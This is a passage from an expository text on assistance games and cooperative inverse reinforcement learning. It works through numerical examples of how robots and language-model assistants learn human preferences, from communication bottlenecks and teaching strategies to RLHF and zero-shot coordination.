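As an illustration, let θ be the brightness a woman wants from a lamp, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The robot sets the lamp to a level a, and the pair loses (a − θ)². If she can send no message, the robot does best to choose 1/2, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12. If she can send one of m messages, she divides the range into m equal bands and names the one that contains θ. The robot then picks the middle of that band. Since each band is 1/m wide, the expected loss is

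(1/m)² / 12 = 1/(12m²)

One bit allows two messages and reduces the loss from 1/12 to 1/48. A second bit reduces it to 1/192. Each further bit doubles the number of messages and divides the loss by four, but no finite number of bits brings it to zero.

Precision about a single quantity is therefore cheap. To be sure of coming within 0.01 of the right brightness, the robot needs 50 bands, which takes 6 bits. To come within 0.001 it needs 500 bands, or 9 bits. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, proves a more general result about agents who exchange messages until their estimates of some quantity differ by at most ε, a framework in which he includes CIRL as a special case. For some problems, every possible method of communication needs a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to log(1/ε). It also grows in proportion to the number of separate tasks on which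 the agents must agree, and this is where the trouble lies for human values. If θ contained a thousand unrelated preferences, each as simple as the lamp, the robot would need about 6,000 bits instead of 6. (*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) proves a similar minimum for a robot that must find the best of N options with few mistakes.)

The human can spread information about θ over many actions because θ stays fixed in CIRL. Ten yes-or-no actions give her 1,024 possible messages about the same lamp. The bottleneck limits how fast the robot can learn, but it limits how much the robot can learn only when time is short or her actions reduce the shared reward.

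Cao reaches a gloomier conclusion, that adding more labelled data cannot by itself take an AI system past the limit set by human feedback. He models feedback in two stages. A person first forms a judgement about what she values and then puts the judgement into words or ratings, and the narrower stage limits the whole. Suppose the system has to work out which of M equally likely targets she has in mind, and loses one point whenever it is wrong. If the feedback carries C bits, the expected loss is at least

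1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 targets and 3 bits of feedback, the system must be wrong at least 60% of the time. Training on more examples doesn't help because each new case has its own target, and the only evidence about that target is a single piece of feedback.

This bound doesn't carry over directly to a CIRL game, because all the human's actions there are evidence about the same θ. A related limit does apply if her own judgement of θ is coarse. If she can tell only whether she wants a dim room or a bright one, repeating herself won't bring the expected loss below 1/48, since the robot can't recover a distinction she never made. CIRL excludes this case by assuming that she knows θ exactly.

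### Typing out the reward function

Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, objects to the idea of a bottleneck. If the human's possible actions include typing on a keyboard, there seems to be an equilibrium in which she writes down her reward function and lets the robot do everything else. Hadfield-Menell agrees. If every keystroke reduces the reward by the same small amount, she can convey a lot about her goals. The only limit is how far she can compress the description, which she does by giving the shortest strings to the goals that are most likely under P₀.

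A theorem in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) seems to support Filan. If a human and an AI system share a payoff but see different parts of the situation, a larger set of messages never lowers their payoff in optimal play, because they can ignore the additional messages and do what they did before.

The guarantee depends on optimal play, which means that both players use the same code. In the lamp example with two messages, "dim" stands for the lower half of the range and "bright" for the upper half. Suppose the robot has them the wrong way round. When θ is in the lower half, it sets the lamp to 3/4 instead of 1/4, which adds (1/2)² to the loss. The expected loss becomes 1/48 + 1/4 = 13/48, more than three times the loss with no message at all. A finer code makes the difference larger:

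| Number of messages | Expected loss, code read correctly | Expected loss, code read backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (silence) | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.318 |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.332 |

Hadfield-Menell worries that coding schemes can be brittle. He points out that in many of them a small change would lead the robot to minimise the human's reward instead of maximising it.

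An imperfect demonstration raises the loss more gradually. Suppose the woman turns the lamp's dial herself and the robot copies her setting. The loss is the square of her error, so if she comes within 0.1 of the brightness she wants, it is at most 0.01. A one-bit code has a higher average loss than that even when the robot reads it correctly, while a two-bit code has a lower one. Hadfield-Menell defends imitation on similar grounds. It relies on the assumption that people can do something like what they want, which he thinks is "not a crazy assumption". He adds that if their worse mistakes are also rarer, there is at least in theory a limit to how badly the robot can do.

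The disadvantage is that demonstrations can carry too little. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and each has one block left to place. The first shape needs both blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants the first shape, to which the robot assigns a probability of 0.2, and she puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is simply building efficiently reasons that she was certain to do this if she wanted the first shape, and had an even chance of doing it if she wanted the second. Its belief in the first shape rises to

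0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

and no further. It puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The paper calls this an inference ceiling, because making the human more rational doesn't raise the robot's belief above one third. If she had put her block on top, the first shape would have been out of reach anyway. So whenever the robot starts with a probability below one third for the first shape, she can do nothing to get it.

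With two possible moves, she could have told the robot which shape it was, since one bit is enough to distinguish two shapes. The robot's way of interpreting her moves limits what it learns here. The paper shows that the robot can become certain of the shape if it expects her to choose her moves informatively, and in this game she loses no reward by choosing them that way. How much an action can convey therefore depends on both players' strategies as well as on the number of actions.

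The robot can make the channel safer by keeping some doubt about the code. A robot that trusts the code completely gains from the two-message lamp code only if the chance that it has the meanings swapped is below one in four. If the chance is exactly one in four and the robot allows for it, it sets the lamp to 3/8 instead of 1/4 on receiving "dim", and the expected loss is 0.068, a little better than silence. If it had the code right, though, this caution raises the expected loss from 0.021 to 0.036. Hadfield-Menell describes inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function with similar doubt. The robot considers a range of reward functions consistent with the written one and uses its uncertainty among them to avoid catastrophic mistakes.

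### Agreeing on the code

Somebody still has to tell the robot which code the human is using. Hadfield-Menell illustrates the difficulty with a robot that watches a person move around a maze and must then act in a similar one. She could solve the maze as well as she can, but if nothing in the training maze matters to her, she can instead use her moves as binary digits, say left for 0 and right for 1, and spell out a reward function of any complexity. There are many such codes, and nothing about the maze favours one over another. In his words, she has turned a preference specification problem into a "preference specification specification problem", and he isn't sure that this makes her much safer. The designer must now work out what her moves mean instead of what she wants. The robot can't check its interpretation by trial and error, because in CIRL it doesn't see the rewards.

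Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare learning with and without a code agreed in advance. In their game the robot does see its reward after every round, so the players can gradually learn to understand each other. Shortfall is measured against about 63% of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies, a benchmark chosen for computational reasons. The guaranteed limit on the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^¾ if the players start with no agreement, but roughly as √T if they have agreed beforehand which sequences of human actions stand for which robot policies. Playing sixteen times as many rounds therefore divides the limit on the average shortfall per round by about two without the agreement and about four with it.

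To change the robot's policy under the faster scheme, the human plays a random string of actions that both players know and then spells out the new policy. With two actions and a thousand rounds, a string of twenty actions keeps the chance of a false alarm below one in a thousand, but she spends those rounds signalling instead of pursuing reward. It is an open question whether players can learn as quickly without any prior agreement.

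The optimal joint policy in CIRL assumes such an agreement. It therefore shows what the human can convey once she and the robot understand each other, but not what it takes to reach that understanding.

People who suggest typing out the reward function usually have a language such as English in mind, and English is not an arbitrary code. Its speakers settled most of its meanings long ago, and a robot trained on a large amount of text already knows them. This is the best reply to Hadfield-Menell's worry, because it greatly reduces the risk that the robot has the whole code backwards. (Standard IRL can't take advantage of it. As he points out, IRL would treat a typed instruction only as a demonstration of how the person would like the robot to talk.)

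But a shared language doesn't help with what the writer fails to think of. The instruction that ruined Wiener's factory owner was clear, but it left out the need to sell the bottles. A robot that treats such an instruction as complete will act as if nothing else mattered. If it treats the instruction as evidence, it will remain unsure about what was left out, so how much the human can tell it will still limit what it knows about the goal.

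### When the best pair leaves the robot unsure

The robot may still not know θ at the end of a game, even under the optimal joint policy. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the main value of studying equilibria in CIRL is to reveal such cases. These alignment problems can't be solved as they stand, and people need to interact more with the robot or give it more information before they deploy it. Improving the robot's inference or the human's teaching wouldn't help, because no other pair of strategies has a higher expected reward.

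But some leftover uncertainty is harmless. Hadfield-Menell considers a robot that can only design computer processors. Its owner's θ may include her views on music and friendship, but these have no bearing on anything the robot can do, so an optimal human-robot pair spends no effort teaching or learning them. He considers it an advantage of assistance games that this narrow learning follows from the definition, so a designer doesn't have to declare the task narrow.

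Some information is relevant but not worth the effort of producing. Hadfield-Menell notes that thinking about what you want, and what kind of person you want to be, takes time and can be psychologically taxing. If each bit the woman sends about the lamp adds 0.01 to her loss, her total expected loss is 0.083 with no bits, 0.031 with one, 0.025 with two and 0.031 with three. The optimal pair therefore stops at two bits, although she could send more, and the robot learns only which quarter of the range she prefers.

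A designer can tell these cases apart by comparing the reward the optimal pair earns with the reward an optimal pair would earn if the robot knew θ from the start. If the two are equal, the remaining uncertainty is harmless. If they differ, the designer can check whether the gap closes when the human has more actions, more time or an easier way to express herself. The lamp's owner would send a third bit if each bit reduced the reward by 0.003, and the woman who wants cocoa needs a third tin.

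When the human can't tell the robot more about the goal, Hadfield-Menell suggests adjusting the robot's behaviour to the amount of normative information it has, for example by limiting how quickly it changes the world. A robot that designs processors might need to know how its owner weighs ten measures of performance. If it could also build factories and buy up electricity, far more of θ would be relevant to its choices, even though she could tell it no more than before.

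## Teaching strategies and learning strategies

The bottleneck limits how much the human can tell the robot, but leaves open what she should tell it and how the robot should respond. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell describes the solutions to a CIRL game as "combinations of a teaching strategy and a learning strategy". The teaching strategy is how the human produces evidence about θ, and the learning strategy is how the robot interprets that evidence and acts on it.

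In the drinks example, the woman gives up no reward by teaching, because she informs the robot by taking down the tin she wants. In other cases, the action with the highest reward may not be the most informative, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues see this tension as central to the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study it in a game small enough to solve by hand.

### Paperclips and staples

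A woman and her robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The value of p paperclips and q staples is therefore

θp + (1 − θ)q

The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. The woman moves first and can make two staples, one of each item, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each item, or 90 paperclips, and the game ends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game as an example of apprenticeship learning, in which a robot watches somebody do a task and then does a similar one alone.

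It is easiest to start with the robot's move. By then the robot has seen all the evidence it will get, so it only has to find the action with the highest expected reward. If E[θ] is the mean of its belief, then

E[θp + (1 − θ)q] = E[θ]·p + (1 − E[θ])·q

because the robot's choice fixes p and q. The spread of the belief makes no difference. A robot that is certain θ is 0.3 should make the same things as a robot that thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. With a mean of m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 90m. The robot should therefore make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

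Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper extends this to a deployment phase of any length. A policy's total reward is a sum of rewards that are each linear in θ, so its expected total reward under the robot's belief equals its total reward at the mean θ. The robot can therefore plan in an ordinary MDP as if the mean were the true θ. If the reward isn't linear in θ, the robot has to average the reward functions instead. The theorem holds only because no more evidence can arrive, which is the case in which Russell accepts averaging.

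Suppose the woman ignores what the robot will learn from her and maximises her own immediate reward, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call demonstration by expert. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples believes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. Likewise, it responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and to one of each with 50 of each. A robot running IRL would do the same, so the paper describes IRL as the best response to an expert demonstrator.

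The woman can do better if she knows how the robot will respond. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, writes out the argument. Counting both players' output, she is really choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each item, and 92 paperclips, which are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. Making one of each is best when neither of the other totals exceeds 51:

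92(1− θ) ≤ 51 and 92θ ≤ 51, so 41/92 ≤ θ ≤ 51/92

or roughly from 0.446 to 0.554. If θ is 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so making one of each loses her 0.02. In return, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

This proves Theorem 3, which states that in some games the human's best response to a robot that expects an expert is not to behave like one. In symbols, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br means "best response to". When the woman makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, which is almost always wrong, but it still makes what she wants. If it later discovers her actual rule, its belief spreads out over the range from 41/92 to 51/92, but the mean is still 0.5, so its action doesn't change. Her strategy and the robot's are then best responses to each other, and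 they also form the optimal pair.

### What the teaching is worth

Theorem 3 doesn't quantify how much the woman gains by teaching. We can calculate this by averaging the total reward over all values of θ.

| Woman's strategy | Robot's strategy | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Always makes 50 of each | 51.50 |
| Expert | Makes more of what she made | 69.00 |
| One of each if θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | Makes more of what she made | 68.11 |
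| One of each if θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | Makes more of what she made | 69.27 |
| Expert | Knows θ and makes what is best | 69.28 |

The item she prefers is worth 3/4 on average, because the larger of θ and 1 − θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. Without learning, the pair therefore earns 2 × 3/4 + 50 = 51.5, and with expert demonstrations it earns 92 × 3/4 = 69. The optimal pair earns whichever of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ is highest, which averages

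92 × [1 − (51/92)²] + 51 × 10/92 = 69.27

If the robot knew θ from the start, the woman would make two of her favourite item and the robot would choose the best of its own three options, for a total of

1.5 + 90 × [1 − (5/9)²] + 50 × 1/9 = 69.28

Learning from an expert is worth 17.5 points here, and deliberate teaching adds only 0.27, less than half a percent of the total. The gain is small because she changes her behaviour for only about one value of θ in nine, though for those values the pair gains 2.5 points on average. However, expert demonstrations left only 0.28 points to gain, and teaching achieves about 98% of that. Nearly all of the remaining 0.006 is reward she gives up by making one of each instead of two of her favourite.

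A more informative teaching strategy can also earn less reward. The strategy in the third row, which the paper uses to illustrate how the robot updates its belief, has cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3. All three of her actions are then equally likely, so each conveys about 1.58 bits, compared with an average of 1.39 bits under the optimal strategy and 1 bit from an expert. Yet this strategy earns less than the expert does. If a woman with a θ of 0.35 made two staples, she would end up with 92 staples, worth 59.8 to her. Under this strategy she makes one paperclip and one staple, and the pair earns 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast CIRL, where learning is worthwhile only if it increases the reward, with research on optimal teaching, where the aim is efficient learning.

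The small gain from teaching is partly due to the numbers in this game. Suppose the robot could make 80 of each item instead of 50. After seeing an expert make two staples, it would expect 67.5 from making 90 staples and 80 from making 80 of each, so it would make 80 of each whatever she did. The pair would earn 81.5 with or without expert demonstrations, and would gain from the robot's learning only if the woman taught. In the optimal pair, she makes two of the same item only if θ is below 11/92 or above 81/92. The robot can then infer a strong preference, and the total rises to 82.32, compared with 82.61 if it knew θ.

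Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn, even when this reduces immediate reward. If a robot assumes expert behaviour, its user has a reason to act differently. They warn that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people teach this way.

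### Showing a robot around a grid

The same paper tests teaching in a larger game, in which a computer program plays the human. The world is a grid with three or ten landmarks, and each landmark produces a feature that fades with distance. The reward on a square is the sum of these features weighted by θ, a list of weights each drawn at random between −1 and 1, so a landmark can raise or lower the reward. For the first half of the game, the human steers the robot, starting in the middle of the map, while the robot learns. The robot then starts again from a random square and moves on its own.

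Calculating the human's exact best response would mean solving a POMDP whose state includes the robot's belief, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximation. Because the reward is linear, two paths that collect the same total of every feature earn the same reward whatever θ is. The robot's IRL method tries to match the totals it has observed. The program playing the human therefore works out φ_θ, the totals that the robot would expect from someone with her θ, and looks for a path τ with totals φ(τ) that maximises

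φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward she collects along the way, and the second is a penalty for misleading the robot. The number η sets the balance between them, and if it is zero, the rule produces an expert demonstration.

In one of the paper's examples, two parts of the map have high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is and little else. The instructive demonstration visits both, and the reward function that the robot infers is much closer to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn values of θ. They measured the robot's regret, the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew θ, and also how far its inferred reward function was from the true one. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages:

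| | Expert demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret, 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Distance from true reward, 3 features | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Distance from true reward, 10 features | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations reduced regret by 98% with three features and by 73% with ten. With ten features, the inferred reward function was almost as inaccurate as before, so the robot had evidently learned enough to act well without learning θ accurately.

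These gains measure something different from the 0.27 points in the office-supplies game, although they look far larger. Regret here covers only the robot's half of the game and leaves out any reward the human gave up while demonstrating. The program playing the human also knew exactly which learning algorithm the robot was using.

A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot expected the human to be. The robot's algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL, treats her as Boltzmann-rational, choosing each path with probability proportional to exp(λ × its reward). At λ = 0 the robot assumes she moves at random, so it learns nothing from her. At very high λ it expects her to take the single best path, and because many values of θ share the same best path, she cannot show it which of them is true. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value of λ.

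A choice between two places, A and B, shows why. If A is better by d, a robot with this model expects her to choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λd)). Suppose she wants to tell it whether d is 0.5 or 1. At λ = 0 the robot expects her to choose A half the time in either case, and at λ = 20 it expects her to choose A almost always in either case. At λ = 2 it expects A 73% of the time if d is 0.5 and 88% of the time if d is 1, so she can convey the difference by how often she visits A. The best λ in the experiment was the one that best let the human convey such differences. It wasn't the most accurate description of the program's behaviour, because the program wasn't making random mistakes.

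### Written rewards, comparisons and debates

A designer who writes down a reward function is choosing a teaching strategy. The usual learning strategy is to take the function literally and maximise it. That would be the right response if she had considered every situation the robot might face, but it is a poor one if she adjusted the reward until the robot behaved well in her tests.

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) keeps the designer's strategy and changes the robot's. It treats the written reward r̃ as evidence about the true reward r*, given the training environment M̃ that she had in mind:

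P(r* | r̃, M̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M̃) · P(r*)

To calculate the first factor on the right, the robot needs a model of how designers write rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states the assumption that a designer is likely to choose a written reward if optimising it produces behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. This assumption doesn't cover behaviour in other environments. If two candidates for r* make the written reward equally sensible in training, the designer's choice doesn't help the robot tell them apart.

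The standard illustration is a robot crossing a map to reach a target. The designer's training maps have grass and dirt but no lava, and she forgets to include lava in her reward function. A literal robot gives lava a value of zero and walks over it if that is the shorter way. A robot using inverse reward design remains uncertain about lava's value, because any value would have led to the same behaviour in training. In the experiments in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, such a robot avoided the lava, even when it had no sensor reading specifically for lava. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. Inverse reward design became harder because the robot had to find a reward function that explained behaviour planned on the classified terrain and also work out how uncertain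 to be about it.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose it thinks the reward for a lava square is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and that a shortcut over three lava squares saves it 0.2 points. The mean reward for lava is zero, so a robot that follows Theorem 2 takes the shortcut, as the literal robot does. The robot in the thesis avoids the shortcut because it plans for the worst of the reward functions it considers plausible, under which it would lose 3 points by crossing the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward would also avoid the shortcut if it had a different prior. For example, if it thought there was a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 points on every lava square and that lava was otherwise harmless, it would expect to lose 3 points on the way across. The suspicion that unfamiliar things may be harmful has to come from the prior or the planning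 rule, and the designer's written reward doesn't specify either of them.

Designers can also change the teaching half of the pair. In another set of experiments in the thesis, people wrote reward functions by adjusting sliders until a simulated robot followed a path they had been shown. In one procedure, they wrote a single reward function that had to work in five environments at once. In the other, they wrote a separate one for each environment, and the robot combined them by multiplying the evidence:

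P(r* | r̃₁, …, r̃_N) ∝ P(r*) · Π P(r̃ₙ | r*, Mₙ)

It then maximised the mean of the resulting belief. Each of the 30 participants in the first study tried both procedures. Writing separate rewards took them less time, and the robot had lower regret in new environments. Participants also rated it easier, with an average of 5.49 against 2.35 on a seven-point scale. A second study, with 60 participants and a simulated robot arm, had similar results.

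The thesis also looks at what makes an environment good for teaching. Participants took longer in environments where few reward functions produced the right path, but the rewards they found there led to lower regret. Once someone finds a reward that works in such an environment, few wrong candidates are left. The separate procedure worked best when each environment contained about half of the relevant features, which kept each problem simple but informative.

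Comparisons are another form of teaching. The human says which of two outcomes she prefers, and the robot fits a reward function to her answers. How much the robot learns depends on the questions. In the office-supplies game, asking the woman whether she prefers two staples or two paperclips reveals no more than an expert demonstration does. The robot can instead ask whether she would rather have 90 staples or 50 of each, and then whether she would rather have 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Her answers show whether θ is below 4/9, between 4/9 and 5/9, or above 5/9, which is all the robot needs to know. If answering doesn't reduce the payoff, the pair earns the full 69.28.

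Hadfield-Menell fits debate into the same scheme. The human's verdicts are the evidence about θ, and the learning strategy is whatever the AI systems do to win those verdicts. Describing a method as a teaching strategy and a learning strategy separates two ways of improving it, though it doesn't make the method a good one. For example, inverse reward design changes how the robot interprets a reward function, while writing separate rewards changes what the designer gives the robot to interpret.

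### Learning and acting together

In all these methods the robot could finish learning before it starts to act. Shah, Freire and colleagues argue against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Rohin Shah explained the argument on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. In what the paper calls reward learning, one module infers what people want and another acts on the result, whereas in assistance a single module does both. The system assumes that an unknown θ affects how the human behaves, and it learns about θ only because doing so helps it earn more reward.

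Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The sensible plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask which filling she wants, and add it. A reward-learning system can't represent this plan, because it treats asking as part of learning and baking as part of acting.

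Suppose the right pie is worth 9 and a wrong one is worth 0, the crust and the filling each take an hour, and every hour that Alice waits after coming home reduces the reward by 1. A robot that guesses has the pie ready on time but gets it right one time in three, so it earns 3 on average. A robot that waits for her answer before starting earns 7, and one that makes the crust before she comes home earns 8.

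Alternating between the two modules wouldn't be enough. If the acting module maximises expected reward under the current belief, with no allowance for what the robot will learn later, the robot makes the crust and then goes straight on to a filling. To stop before the filling, it has to plan on getting an answer later.

A second benefit is that the robot asks only relevant questions. Hadfield-Menell's processor-designing robot, for example, has no need to learn its owner's taste in music. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn all of θ. It asks its owner what time she likes to have dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and eventually where she would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. An assistance robot would not ask the last question until an invasion looked likely, even though all the answers are real facts about her preferences.

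The third benefit is that the robot can learn from what people do while helping them. If it sees someone collecting the ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A reward-learning system could watch them make a whole pie and then help with the next one.

Shah and his colleagues prove, however, that reward learning is equivalent to assistance when the interaction has two phases, with communication in the first and action in the second. The office-supplies game nearly has this form, although the woman's items also have value in themselves. The robot sees her act once, updates its belief once and then works alone, so a separate learning module would give it everything it needs. Separating learning from action becomes harmful when evidence can still arrive after the robot has begun to act.

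### Training language-model assistants

Language model developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which separates the teaching strategy from the learning strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as replacing an engineer's hand-written reward function with one learned from people's judgements. Typically, annotators compare two replies to the same request, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. The annotators' teaching strategy is to pick the reply that looks better to them, and the learning strategy is to treat the fitted reward model as the goal.

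*AssistanceZero* (2025) criticises this pair in terms of assistance games. Annotators can be fooled, so training can reward a reply that only looks good. The method also gives the model little reason to remain uncertain about what the user wants or to ask a clarifying question. The paper also objects to assistants that complete a programmer's code by predicting what she would type next, which is a milder form of the mistake made by the robot that washed its own face. It argues that an assistant's actions should complement the user's and not merely predict or replace them.

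Comparisons can teach an assistant not to ask questions even when asking would earn more on average. Suppose users ask an assistant to book a table at "the Italian restaurant" in a town that has two, and 60% of them mean the nearer one. The right booking is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and answering a question first reduces the reward by 1. Booking the nearer restaurant without asking earns 6 on average, and asking earns 9. Annotators who each have one restaurant in mind then compare the two finished conversations. The 60% who wanted the nearer one prefer the guess, which gave them 10 rather than 9. The other 40% prefer the question, which gave them 9 rather than 0. The guess wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher and the assistant learns not to ask.

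The comparisons record which conversation each annotator preferred but not by how much. If the annotators gave marks out of ten instead, asking would average 9 and guessing 6. Some noise in their choices would also help. Suppose the annotators are Boltzmann-rational with λ = 1. Those who wanted the nearer restaurant see a difference of only one point, so just 73% of them choose the guess, and almost none of the others do. The guess then wins only 44% of the comparisons, and the assistant learns to ask. As in the grid experiment, slightly noisy choices carry information about how strong a preference is, which perfectly consistent choices would hide.

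Learning has to continue after RLHF training ends, because the person who asks for a table is usually not one of the annotators. She has her own θ, and what she types is new evidence about it. RLHF therefore doesn't usually fit the two-phase form for which Shah and his colleagues proved that nothing is lost, though a defender might argue that it does because annotators provide the evidence first and the assistant acts later.

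This objection concerns how the trained assistant behaves, and it doesn't rule out training it with human feedback. On TalkRL, Shah says that developers can use human feedback to train a system that behaves like an assistance robot or one that behaves like a reward learner. In the restaurant example, asking for marks instead of comparisons is enough to change which one they get.

*AssistanceZero* trains the assistant directly in an assistance game. The paper treats the human as another agent in the same environment, whereas RLHF treats her as an outside source of feedback. It tests the assistant in a Minecraft building game, where the assistant helps a player build something without being told what it is. Assistants trained this way greatly outperformed those trained by imitation, both with simulated players and with real people.

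Such an assistant gains nothing by fooling the human, because its reward depends on the true goal and not on her opinion of its work. But to train it, the developers must calculate that reward. They can do this in a building game, where they choose the goal themselves, but nobody has a formula for the θ of a person asking for advice. The assistant also learns to respond to a model of how people play that stays fixed during training. The paper compares several such models to find out which produces the most helpful assistant.

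## How the two sides come to use matching strategies

An assistant that has learned to respond to one model of people may do badly with someone who behaves differently. The optimal joint policy avoids this problem because the imaginary coordinator instructs both players before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program the human this way. They leave to future research how two independent players come to use strategies that are best responses to each other.

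### When several codes are equally good

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of the difficulty. A human can press a blue button or a red one, and her robot then picks up a blue object or a red one. They can use the blue button for the blue object and the red button for the red one, or the other way round. If both use the same code, she always gets the object she wants, so each code belongs to an optimal pair of strategies. But if she uses one code and the robot uses the other, it picks up the wrong object every time.

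In the drinks example, the woman loses a point by taking down the tin she doesn't want, so one pair of strategies is better than all the others. In the buttons example, both codes earn the same reward. The problem gets worse with more buttons, since ten buttons and ten objects allow 3,628,800 codes. If each player picks one at random, the robot brings the right object one time in ten on average, which is no better than if it ignored her.

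People would probably match the colours. Fisac and colleagues note that people with several workable conventions tend to choose the most salient one, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. The definition of a CIRL game has no term for salience. It specifies what each button does and what each object is worth, but not that a blue button makes people think of a blue object.

AI researchers have the same problem when they pair systems trained separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers and earn a point if they choose the same one. They can only guess, so they earn 0.1 points on average. If matching on one of the levers earns only 0.9 points, no optimal pair of strategies uses that lever, but both strangers should choose it, because they are then sure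 to match and earn 0.9, whereas guessing among the other nine earns 0.11 on average.

Programs that learned the game by playing with copies of themselves scored the full point in training but failed to coordinate with programs trained separately. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, randomly relabels the levers for each player during training, so arbitrary habits no longer help the players match. Programs trained this way chose the 0.9 lever. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, programs trained with other-play also scored higher with unfamiliar programs and, in preliminary tests, with people.

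The same thing can happen in a CIRL game. Suppose that the right one of two objects is worth 10, pressing either of two unmarked buttons is free, and pointing at an object reduces the reward by 1. The optimal pair uses the buttons and earns 10. Strangers who try the buttons earn 5 on average, and strangers who point earn 9. If a designer calculates the optimal joint policy and installs the robot's half of it, the robot will suit only a user who happens to know the code. Expected reward can still be the standard, but the designer has to average over the strategies that users might bring as well as over θ. (Over repeated rounds, the human could notice the mistake and switch buttons, and researchers have designed learning algorithms for both players.)

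Sometimes a situation contains several indistinguishable things, such as two identical cups on a table. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that the players then still don't know what to coordinate on after arbitrary conventions are removed. The paper gives them an additional signal, which is what they are both attending to.

### Levels of reasoning

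When an action is useful in itself, the players can reason from what the human would do if nobody were learning from her, which is a better starting point than a random code. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. The robot watches a person walk to a destination she can reach equally well over the grass or along the pavement, which is always allowed.

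- A literal human just wants to get there. If the grass is off limits she takes the pavement, and if it is allowed she takes either route half the time.
- A literal robot assumes that she is literal. If it starts with equal belief in the two possibilities and sees her on the pavement, its belief that the grass is off limits rises to 1 / (1 + ½), or two thirds.
- A pedagogic human knows how a literal robot would interpret her. If the grass is allowed, she always walks on it.
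- A pragmatic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. If it sees her on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is certainly off limits.

H₀ is the literal human and R₀ is the robot's best response to her. H₁ is a human strategy that does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the best response to H₁. The players could continue to H₂ and so on. This method selects a code without prior agreement, provided that the literal human's actions already depend on what she wants. It doesn't help with the two buttons, because a literal human has no reason to press either.

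Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) give another example in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*. Green and red blocks lie close together on a table, with a blue block further off, and a teacher wants to show that blue belongs next to green. If she moves the blue block to the green one, it ends up near the red one too. Moving the green block to the blue one makes her goal clear. In their experiments with simulated robot arms, learning was faster with a pedagogic teacher and a pragmatic learner than with a literal pair, particularly when there were few demonstrations. But the researchers trained both sides, which a designer with human users can't do.

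### A robot that expects to be taught

Fisac and colleagues proposed building pragmatic robots on the grounds that people are good at this kind of reasoning. They replace the perfectly rational human of the 2016 paper with a Boltzmann-rational one, who chooses action aᴴ with probability

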